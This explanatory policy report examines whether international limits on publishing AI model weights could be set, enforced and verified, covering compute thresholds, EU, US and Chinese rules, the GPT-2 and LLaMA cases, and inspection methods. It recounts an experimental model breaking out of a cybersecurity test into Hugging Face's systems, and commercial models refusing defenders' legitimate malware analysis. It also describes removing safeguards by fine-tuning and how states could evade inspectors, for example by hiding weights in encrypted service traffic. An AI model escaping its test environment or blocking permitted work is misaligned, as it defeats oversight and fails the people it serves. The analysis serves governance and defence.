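# Could international limits on releasing model weights be verified and enforced?

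## What would an international limit restrict, and which models would it cover?

An international limit on releasing model weights would be an agreement among states to stop developers from publishing the most capable AI models for anyone to download. No binding agreement of this kind exists. Governments have written national and regional rules that touch on weights, and researchers have proposed international ones, but as of early December 2026 each government decides for itself what its developers may publish. The United States and China, home to the leading developers, have so far only set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents involving advanced AI, both in September 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

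Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. The US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, explains in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that a developer first designs and codes an architecture, meaning an arrangement of mathematical operations. The model's outputs are mostly meaningless until training, when an algorithm uses large quantities of data to adjust the weights step by step and improve the outputs. The agency regards the weights as valuable property because the architecture and supporting code are often already public, or are easier to reconstruct than a new set of weights is to train. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further to change its behaviour, at a small fraction of the original cost.

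An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and other people can use the model only through a hosted service such as a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. Some models fall in between, and Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief on Chinese models, describes a gradient from models that nobody outside the company can use to models that are free to download under various licences. Many people call a model "open source" only if the developer also releases its training data and code, which is uncommon. Chinese officials and journalists usually include open-weight models in the term.

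Weights can leave a developer in four ways:

- Publication: the developer posts the file for anyone to take. The Beijing startup Moonshot AI did this with its Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026.
- Private transfer: the developer gives a copy to a chosen recipient, for example by licensing the model to a foreign company that runs it in its own data centre.
- Leak: someone with permission to use the file passes it on without permission to share it.
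- Theft: an intruder, or an employee working for one, copies the file.

Read narrowly, a limit on release covers only the publication of weights, which is deliberate and public. A stolen copy can do the same things as a published one, and the Bureau of Industry and Security judged that some risk of theft or diversion remains even when the foreign holder has passed official checks and is in an allied country with strong export controls. States that wanted to keep a capability out of circulation would therefore also need rules on transfers and security. Even those rules would not cover distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, which can pass on some of a model's abilities without anyone obtaining its weights.

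### Measuring a model by its training computation

Nobody proposes to restrict every model, so a limit needs a trigger. The usual choice is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, and the thresholds in current use are 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

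training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters here are the weights, and a token is a word or a piece of one. The factor of six is roughly the number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Passing the token forward takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backward from the error to find how each weight should change takes about four more. The formula counts only active parameters because many large models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which each token passes through a small part of the network. The idle parameters still take up room in the file, but they add almost nothing to the computation for that token. The formula leaves out some computation, including abandoned runs and the handling of very long texts.

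### The European, American and Chinese rules

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk (Article 51). The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, using criteria that include parameter count, benchmark results and number of users, and it can change the threshold. Developers of models classed as posing a systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

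The Act exempts developers who publish weights under a free licence from some of its paperwork, unless the model poses a systemic risk. Even then, it does not forbid publication. But the Act's requirements are hard to apply to open models, because a developer can do little to secure weights it has already made public or to track incidents on machines it does not control.

The American rule of January 2025 created a new export classification, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 FLOP or more. Exporting these weights to any recipient in any country, including allies, required a licence. Officials were to weigh the sensitivity of the destination, the power of the model and the security measures the recipient had agreed to. Published weights were exempt, and so were the weights of any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if its training had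 passed 10^26 FLOP. Restricting a model achieves little when anyone can download a better one. But these exemptions meant that each record-setting open release would have shrunk the set of controlled models, and that a developer could take its own model out of the control by publishing it. Exemptions for published material are common in export law, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which some forty states coordinate their export controls, has one too.

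Companies never had to comply with the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the rule and would not enforce it. In November 2026 the department issued a rule on remote access to American AI technology, according to *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026).

China's proposal is the newest of the three. On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (2026), together with the Ministry of Science and Technology, published Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of the catalogue of technologies that Chinese companies may not export or may export only with a licence. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Rong (2026), in *No Getting Away Now, China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, sets out the tests for large models. The core technology of a model becomes restricted if it meets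 any one of these:

- training computation of at least 10^26 FLOP
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- capabilities at a "globally leading level", which Rong glosses as a rank in the top 10

Press accounts differ on the wording of the ranking test. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) mentions only "certain world-leading capabilities" and gives no number. Rong's summary gives a number but does not name the ranking or the body that compiles it. Separate tests based on training data apply to models of any size. Models that provide services after training on what Chinese law calls "important data" would be restricted, and those trained on "core data" could not leave the country at all.

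Under the draft, the catalogue does not cover technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. A new open-source release of a restricted model counts as an export and needs a licence, but the licence is automatic. Xie and Huang (2026), in *Ministry of Commerce Details the Revision of China's Export Catalogue*, quote the ministry as saying, roughly, that a company can export as soon as it files. Installing a restricted model on machines abroad also counts as an export, but using one through an API, a website or an app does not.

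Early practice matches the permissive reading. The state-linked commentator Yuyuan Tantian reports in *What Is "China's AI Ban" About?* (2026) that two leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, registered under the interim procedure and went ahead with open releases within days of the announcement. The public consultation closed on 15 November, and no final catalogue appears to have been published by early December.

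None of the three rules limits release. The European one attaches duties to large open models, the American one exempted them, and the Chinese draft would approve them automatically. The Chinese draft comes closest to a limit, because a developer would have to file with the government before publishing a restricted model, and officials could later make the automatic licence discretionary. AsiaOne cites a Reuters report from July that Chinese authorities had discussed tighter limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI, which would restrict overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

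### How the tests sort actual models

The choice of trigger can decide whether a rule covers a model at all. Take a mixture-of-experts model with 2.5 trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, trained on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

This is just below the European threshold and about one-eleventh of 10^26 FLOP, yet the model is well above the Chinese parameter threshold. Training on a further 3.5 trillion tokens would put it over the European threshold, while reaching 10^26 FLOP would take about 333 trillion tokens in total. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, has about a sixth of the parameters of the model in the example but took four times the computation to train. All of its 405 billion parameters are active, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

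Anyone can check a model's parameter count once its weights are public, but the count is a poor guide to ability, and developers can design around it. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both exceed the Chinese threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion, does not, so only the ranking test would cover it, since Rong places it among the world's top ten. Its weights are already public, however, which puts it outside the draft's scope in any case. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 has more than 2 trillion parameters and is closed, so the public-domain exclusion does not apply, and the draft would restrict it more tightly than the models that anyone can download.

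A test based on ranking, such as whether a model is in the top ten, always covers the same number of models, however harmless or dangerous they are. A model's rank can change within a month because a competitor released something better, and a developer cannot know the rank before testing the model against the others. In an international agreement, such a test would restrict whichever countries were ahead, and they might be the least willing to accept it.

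### Arguments over compute thresholds

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a regulator can know a model will cross it while there is still time to act. Developers plan large training runs months ahead and can estimate the total compute from the formula above before a run begins. Such runs are also hard to hide, because training the most advanced models takes large clusters of specialised chips. How inspectors might measure a run is a separate problem, but the clusters would give them something physical to examine. Compute has also tracked capability fairly well across the history of the field. States can write a compute threshold into an agreement without sharing test materials, and small developers would fall below it.

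Critics reply that computation is an unreliable measure of danger. Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argued that the relationship between computation and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed threshold to predict risk. The clearest reason is that better algorithms reduce the computation a given capability requires. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. If that rate held, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP would take 10^25 a little over two years later, and could fall below a threshold that had once covered it. In a recent example, Moonshot stated on its official WeChat account that it had raised its computing efficiency by 250 percent on constrained hardware, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes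 global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). The figure is the company's own, but its Kimi K3 model ranked third in the world at its release on tests by the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis.

Distillation also weakens the threshold. The computation used to train the original model does not count towards the copy's total, so the copy can gain abilities that took a lot of computation to develop while using little itself. The European rules partly address this by counting computation spent on generating synthetic training data, but it is hard to see how a developer could account for the computation that went into training a rival's model whose outputs it used.

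A figure fixed on the day of release also doesn't account for computation used after training. Many models now give better answers when they work on a problem for longer, and users of an open-weight model decide how much computing power to give it.

A small model trained only on biological sequences could be dangerous at a scale where a general chatbot would be of no concern. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, allowed for this. Developers had to report general models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data was 10^23, a thousand times lower. A lower threshold seems sensible for biology, but this approach depends on somebody identifying the dangerous field in advance.

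### Triggers based on tested capabilities

A limit could instead cover models that pass a set mark on capability tests. Testers might check whether novices who use the model complete a laboratory procedure more often than novices with a search engine, or whether the model can find and exploit a software flaw unaided. Such tests are much closer to what governments say they fear. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified its control on weights by saying that models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, or support cyberattacks. But it defined the rule's threshold by training compute, measured in FLOP, presumably because a number is easier to administer.

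Capability triggers can also be numerical. China's draft includes numerical triggers for AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. By Rong's account, an agent's planning technology would be restricted if it can break a task into a chain of at least 20 subtasks with 80 percent accuracy and complete 90 percent of them. Another threshold covers tool use and is set at 200 third-party tools, chosen correctly 90 percent of the time. Success rates depend on how difficult the tasks are, so a mediocre agent could meet these thresholds if the tasks were easy enough. An international agreement would have to specify the tasks and the graders as well as the percentages.

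The more serious weakness is that a test needs a finished model. By then the developer has spent the money and wants to release the model, and the weights can already be stolen. A high score shows that the model has the ability being tested, but a low score is only weak evidence that it doesn't. The testers may not have found the best way to prompt the model, a developer that wants to publish has little reason to look hard for the ability, and fine-tuning after release can bring out abilities that the tests missed.

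For these reasons, some defenders of compute thresholds would use them only to pick out models for closer examination. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) proposes this, with the results of the examination determining what to do about each model. The AI Act already works in a similar way, since developers can contest the presumption that applies to models above its threshold, and regulators can designate models below it. This approach also looks the most workable for a limit on release, provided the threshold is low enough to catch efficient models and fields such as biology have their own, lower threshold.

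Someone would also have to keep updating the filter. The European Commission can amend its threshold without a new act of parliament. The Chinese ministries have promised to update their catalogue and remove technologies that are no longer advanced, according to answers Wallstreetcn printed in *Two Ministries Plan to Prohibit or Restrict Exports of 40 Technologies* (2026). States bound by a treaty would have to agree on each revision or delegate the job to a body they all trusted. By Epoch AI's estimate, the filter would need revising every year or two.

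## Can weights be held back, or recalled once they spread?

Whatever trigger countries agreed on, a limit would fail if developers could not keep the restricted weights from getting out. OpenAI publicly tried to hold weights back with GPT-2 in 2019, as did Meta with LLaMA in 2023. No law required either company to do so, so their experience is better evidence of what a developer can do alone than of what a binding rule could achieve.

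### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version. It kept back the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) says OpenAI was concerned that people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale, such as fake news articles, impersonations and phishing messages. The company called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was right. It knew that some researchers could already reproduce the work, but reasoned that holding back the weights would limit how many organisations did so at first and leave more time for discussion.

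In May OpenAI turned this into a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time so that people could study each before the next came out.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| 20 August | 774 million | 50% |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

Outside partners studied the larger versions in the meantime. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of its text, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version half its size. The small difference made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model. By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it had found some discussion of using the model for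 spam and phishing and acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. The lack of observed misuse is weak evidence that the delay prevented harm, because if GPT-2 was never much use to spammers, there would have been little misuse even without the delay.

Other groups caught up quickly. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Several developers held models back even though no agreement required it. Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for sharing models, decided against releasing a large GPT-2 model, and AI21 Labs published only a small version of its own text generator.

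On 22 August, two master's students at Brown University published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google supplied, and wrote that the two students had no previous experience in language modelling. The students adapted the code of Grover, a similar model, and rebuilt the training data from links upvoted on Reddit. Their copy predicted text about as well as the original on most of the test datasets. The team argued that withholding the model gave little protection because so many people could replicate it, and that researchers needed such models to detect machine-written text. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 about eleven weeks later.

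GPT-2 shows that a developer can delay its own release but cannot stop others from catching up, as two students with borrowed computing power did within six months. Students with those resources could not train a rival to today's largest models, so a limit would now need the cooperation of far fewer developers. But those developers have much more money at stake than the groups that held back in 2019.

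### The LLaMA leak

Meta instead gave the weights of LLaMA, a family of four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, to outsiders it chose. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), published on 24 February, Meta invited researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry to apply, and promised to decide case by case. Recipients had to accept a licence that ruled out commercial use.

The arrangement lasted a week, until someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan on 3 March, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. The link was a torrent, which lets downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another without a central server. In Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, a Meta spokesperson did not deny the leak, acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process, and defended the release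 strategy. Meta sent copyright notices to websites that hosted copies, and at least one repository on the code-sharing site GitHub went offline, but the notices could not remove copies on private machines. Users soon ran the largest version on a single Nvidia chip and the 13-billion-parameter version on a MacBook Pro, according to *Runaway LLaMA*.

Modified versions followed within days. On 13 March a Stanford team announced Alpaca, made by fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 examples written by one of OpenAI's models. The team spent less than $500 on the examples and less than $100 on three hours of training (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023, *Alpaca*). In a blind comparison by five of the team's students, Alpaca won 90 times and the OpenAI model 89. The test was small and the judges had helped make Alpaca, but the result suggested that a few hundred dollars could turn a raw model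 into a capable assistant. The team worked under Meta's licence and asked Meta for guidance before publishing Alpaca's weights. After the leak, anyone else could follow the same recipe without asking. Stanford later switched off its public demo, partly because the content filters were inadequate, but it had already published the training data and the recipe.

In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread widely, given its "seemingly minimal protections" (US Senate, 2023). They asked how many researchers had received the weights, how Meta had vetted them, and whether it had considered offering the model through an API. They also accepted that open models help research and competition. Six weeks later, on 18 July, Meta released the successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download and allowed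 commercial use. Meta (2023) argued that openness was safer because more people could find and fix a model's faults. It also said it had received more than 100,000 requests for access to the first LLaMA.

That number helps explain why the arrangement was so fragile. If each recipient independently has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak is about 1 percent with 10 recipients and about 63 percent (1 − 0.999^1000) with 1,000. Careful vetting lowers the risk from each recipient, but adding enough recipients cancels the gain.

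Weights held by smaller groups have leaked too. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that in 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. In January 2024 a model belonging to the French developer Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

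### How well closed developers guard their weights

The developers of the leading closed models, unlike these companies, are trying to keep their weights in-house permanently. Outsiders can't easily judge how well they have succeeded. A spy who copies a file, unlike someone who posts a torrent, has every reason to keep quiet, and the developer may never find out or may choose not to tell. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology, though not its models. The public learned of it more than a year later, from the *New York Times*. A theft of weights in 2025 or 2026 could still be secret today, so a lack of public reports would not show that the weights are safe.

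Security researchers are not confident that developers can protect withheld weights from theft. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND described 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's systems and steal weights, and judged that protection against the most capable states would take years of further investment. An agreement to withhold weights would make them more valuable to steal, because a thief could no longer wait for a comparable model to be released for free.

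### Why a release cannot be undone

A company can shut off a hosted service in minutes. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists what the developer of a closed model can still do after launch: update the safety filters, monitor use, cut off a customer or shut the model down. None of this works on a copy someone else has downloaded. A corrected version helps only users who choose to install it, and people with bad intentions will keep the old one.

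The size of the file offers little protection. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes up 4 bits, a common compressed format, the calculation is:

2.8 × 10^12 parameters × 4 bits = 1.12 × 10^13 bits = 1.4 terabytes

A portable drive can hold 1.4 terabytes of weights. A connection of 10 gigabits per second, which is ordinary in a data centre, can copy them in about 19 minutes. If every holder passed the file to one new person in each 19-minute round, one copy would become 1,024 in a little over three hours. A household connection of 100 megabits per second would need about 31 hours per copy, which is slow but still practical.

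Before release, the large size of model weights can help a developer protect them from theft. In 2025, Anthropic introduced limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its strongest models' weights. If an intruder could copy out only 10 megabits per second, stealing a file the size of Kimi K3 would take 13 days, which would give the developer a reasonable chance of noticing.

Running Kimi K3 is harder than copying it. The weights alone would fill eighteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the model needs more memory to run. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI with the developer Z.AI, concludes that the danger of misuse of the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced groups, because serving and fine-tuning these models takes substantial computing power and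 expertise. This protection seems to weaken over time, since users adapted LLaMA to consumer hardware within weeks, but Kimi K3 has about 43 times as many parameters as the largest LLaMA.

### What happens to safeguards

Developers of closed models rely heavily on safeguards outside the model, such as filters that screen requests and staff who ban abusive customers. Publishing the weights removes these safeguards. The main one left is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can fine-tune it away. Tse and colleagues add that fine-tuning for harmless purposes can weaken refusals by accident, and that one person who strips out the safeguards can share the altered model with everyone else.

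Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that safeguards did little to hinder its tests of recent open models' hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* (July 2026) reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals with little effort.

A developer can instead try to keep the dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for fairly small models. The models still lacked the knowledge after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such material, far more than models with conventional safeguards could withstand, but they could use the information if someone supplied it in a prompt.

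Filtering would probably work less well against hacking, because much of hacking relies on ordinary programming skill, which no developer wants to remove. States could require filtering as a condition of release, but it seems unlikely to replace the need for a limit on models with strong hacking ability.

### What a delay is worth

If weights cannot be recalled and rivals eventually catch up, a limit mostly gives defenders time. To estimate how much time the current gap between closed and open models gives them, AISI ran models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated company networks, then matched each open model to an earlier closed model that performed similarly. On the short tasks, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed like closed models from February, a lag of four months. On the longest network attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it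 got as far as a closed model from November 2025, a lag of just under seven months. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

If a closed model shows a new hacking ability in January, defenders might expect a downloadable model to match it between May and August. A limit that held open models back another six months would shift that period to November through February, provided every capable developer complied and nobody stole the weights. Defenders would have to use the extra time to find and repair vulnerable software.

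The estimate is less precise than it looks because the simulated networks had no active defenders, AISI did not try hard to get the best out of the open models, and it tested only hacking. AISI also made the measurements before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3. Past lags do not show how soon open models will match a sudden jump like the one AISI saw in April 2026 with Mythos Preview. Anthropic kept that model from general release because of its hacking ability. Uren (2026) argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open models had already advanced enough that withholding Mythos no longer mattered. AISI's results suggest otherwise, at least for mid-2026, because the best open models it tested matched closed models released before Mythos.

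### Whether defenders need the weights too

Supporters of open weights reply that delay also holds back the people who protect computer systems. The supporters' joint statement, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), came out on 24 July. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reported 32 signatories on the first day, including Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI, and the list later grew to more than 200, including Google. The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights once they are published and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse, but they still oppose a ban. They argue that defenders need models of comparable ability when attackers use advanced AI, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or products built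 on open models, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome, but their argument should still be judged on its merits.

One incident from the summer of 2026 supports them. An experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hall recounts in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that Hugging Face first turned to commercial American models to investigate, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. But Zhang doubts that defenders gain more than attackers overall, since an attacker needs only one success while a defender has to cover every weakness. Early polling of experts also suggests that attackers may have the advantage in the short term.

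The incident shows that defenders need models that will do the work, but not that everyone should have the weights. Some developers already offer vetted defenders a hosted version with fewer refusals. But a hospital or a bank may not want to send details of a break-in to an outside company. Giving all such organisations their own copies would create thousands of recipients, any of which could leak the weights, as happened with LLaMA.

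Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Hall interviewed, raises a different objection, that restricting American developers will not stop malicious users from getting comparable models elsewhere. This is a strong argument against one country acting alone and the main reason to seek an international limit. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, thinks an American ban would be a big mistake even though nobody can recall a downloaded model. Most of the capable open models are Chinese. Hedlin argues that if the United States had none of its own, China could see any American proposal for joint safety rules as an attempt to hobble its industry, but if both countries published leading models, they would be giving up comparable things.

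## Could governments tell whether a limit was being kept?

If the United States and China both agreed to a limit, each would want to know that the other was keeping it. Verification, meaning the checking of compliance, would have to answer three questions:

- Does a model exist that the limit covers?
- Has anyone published its weights?
- Has anyone passed the weights on in secret?

Governments can easily detect the publication of model weights. With years of preparation, they could also detect a large training run, because it needs so much hardware. Nobody has a reliable way to detect a secret transfer of weights.

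### Published weights

A developer can't hide a public release of model weights, because every government can download the file and test it. They would all be testing the same file, whereas the developer of a hosted model could give testers a weaker version than its customers get.

Governments can learn a good deal about a model even before its weights are published. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published joint test results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The testers must have used a hosted version, and they ran only some of their tests because of the way it was hosted.

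One test asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, the strongest open model in June. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choosing on the target, while the most capable models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws. On the simulated 32-step network attack, it reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. The published weights carry a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Outsiders can now repeat such tests.

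Under a limit based on tested capabilities, a government could have used those results to object four days before the planned release. A compute threshold would be harder to check this way. The published file shows how many parameters a model has, but not how many tokens it was trained on. A developer could therefore halve the apparent computation by declaring half the tokens it used. Testers might notice that the model was surprisingly good for the declared amount of training, but that would prove little.

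### Secret transfers and disputed leaks

Copying weights leaves the original in place. An intelligence agency that received a copy could run it for years without showing the outputs to anyone.

Inspectors could try to stop the file at the door. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest strong security around the weights and close monitoring of the data centre, including joint monitoring of its network traffic. But a busy hosted service gives a smuggler plenty of cover. If each token takes about 4 bytes of text, a service that sends out a trillion tokens a day produces:

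10^12 tokens × 4 bytes = 4 terabytes a day

Kimi K3's weights, at 1.4 terabytes, would be about a third of the data sent in one day's replies. An operator working for the state could encrypt the weights and send them out in pieces disguised as ordinary traffic. Inspectors could not detect this by measuring the volume of data, so they would have to sample the replies and confirm that the declared model had produced them.

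If restricted weights appeared in public, the dispute would be over who had put them there. A state could tell a developer to post the file anonymously and then report a theft. The real leaks of LLaMA and Mistral's model would make that false report easier to believe. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, notes that states often cannot discover who is behind a cyberattack because attackers can hide its source.

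Watermarks are hidden patterns that can help trace where a model or its output came from. Some developers put them in a model's outputs, but Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, values these mainly as evidence after the fact and warns that skilled attackers can often defeat them. A watermark in the weights would be more useful for tracing a leak, because a developer can mark each recipient's copy differently. Mistral's chief executive said the company's leaked model carried such a mark. A state that planned to leak its own model could leave the mark out.

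Ancestry tests compare two models to see whether one descends from the other. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a modified copy still resembles its parent. In June 2024 a Beijing team showed that Llama3-V, released by a group of Stanford students, was a lightly altered copy of the team's own model. The two models' weights matched apart from small random changes, and both could read ancient characters on bamboo slips, a skill the team had taught its model using unpublished data. The students withdrew Llama3-V. A distilled model is harder to trace because its weights are new and only its outputs resemble the original's.

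Even a perfect ancestry test could show only that a file came from Moonshot, not whether the company, a spy or a bribed employee had posted it. States could avoid the question of intent by agreeing that each is responsible for any release of its restricted weights, whatever the cause. That would encourage better security, but a rival could then steal a state's model and publish it to put that state in breach.

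### Checking training step by step

Most research on verification concerns agreements that limit training. Scher and Thiergart wrote their report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. They assume that states would spend billions of dollars on cheating, and Harack and colleagues make similarly pessimistic assumptions. Put together, their proposals would work roughly like this:

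1. Register the chips. Owners declare how many AI chips they have and where. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, so inspectors can record new chips as they leave. The millions already in use are harder to find, because nobody has kept a central record.
2. Inspect the data centres. Inspectors compare a random sample of chips with the registry, install cameras and watch the exits so that nobody can move chips to a secret site.
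3. Record the workloads. Operators log what their chips do. If inspectors can confirm what the chips were doing for nearly all the available hours, too few hours remain for a forbidden training run.
4. Re-run a sample. While a job runs, the operator hands over a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes the data without revealing it. Inspectors later choose parts of the job, and a data centre that both sides have built and checked repeats them. It reports only whether the results match.
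5. Look for what nobody declared. Intelligence agencies study satellite images and electricity use, and officials interview researchers and protect whistleblowers.

Re-running is the hardest step politically. A government may count its model's code and weights among its most sensitive secrets, and it would have to believe that the shared facility could not leak them.

Scher and Thiergart also describe a method that needs no access to code. Inspectors would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The slow connections would hamper the training of large models, which requires chips to exchange a lot of data, but the groups could still answer customers' text questions. However, slow connections would also hinder services that handle images or video, and developers might find training methods that need less communication.

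Whistleblowers could reveal things that cameras would not show. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains MIRI's draft treaty, estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. The treaty would offer informants asylum. Harack and colleagues think evidence from people is quick to arrange but too unreliable to support an agreement on its own.

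### How many chips inspectors would have to find

An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform at most about 990 trillion operations a second at the precision common in training. Suppose a training run achieves about 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds and a week is about 600,000, so the number of chips needed is:

10^26 FLOP in 90 days: 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 32,000 chips

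10^21 FLOP in a week: 10^21 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 6 × 10^5) ≈ 4 chips

A training run at the American and Chinese thresholds would use 32,000 chips, and a substantial fine-tune would use four. Scher and colleagues judge that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Inspectors would therefore have a good chance of finding the training run if its chips were all in one place, but almost no chance of finding the fine-tune, because four chips fit in a single server.

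A cheating state could spread the chips over 32 sites of 1,000 each, and Harack and colleagues assume that training across many sites will lose little efficiency. It could also use 3,200 chips and train for 900 days. Some of the chips might come from smugglers. Gomes cites an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At the MIRI paper's price of about $31,000 per chip, that is roughly 5,000 chips, or a sixth of the number in the example.

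Better algorithms also make the search harder. If they cut the computation needed by two-thirds each year, work that takes 32,000 chips would take about 1,200 three years later. Inspectors would then be looking for clusters so small that MIRI's researchers are not sure anyone can find them.

### What is ready and what is not

The estimates below are for development time once serious work begins, so they do not predict when a method will be in use.

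| Method | Expected time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chip owners and locations | Under 1 year | Scher and Thiergart |
| Counting chips and installing cameras in data centres | Under 1 year | Scher and Thiergart |
| Custody records through the chip supply chain | 1 to 3 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Chips that reveal tampering | 1 to 5 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Locating chips by signal delay | 2 to 4 years | Scher and Thiergart |
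| Secure processor fitted beside an existing chip | 1 to 2 years, then about 1 year to produce and install | Scher and Thiergart |
| Checking equipment outside the chip, for example in the network | Possibly several months | Harack and colleagues |
| Verified rules on what data centres compute | Not possible today; possible after five years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |

The methods that take under a year rely on people with access to buildings. Scher and Thiergart argue that this access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet, so governments that need to move quickly could send more inspectors. But registries and cameras only show where the chips are. Showing what the chips compute is harder, and accounts for most of the five years in the Oxford estimate.

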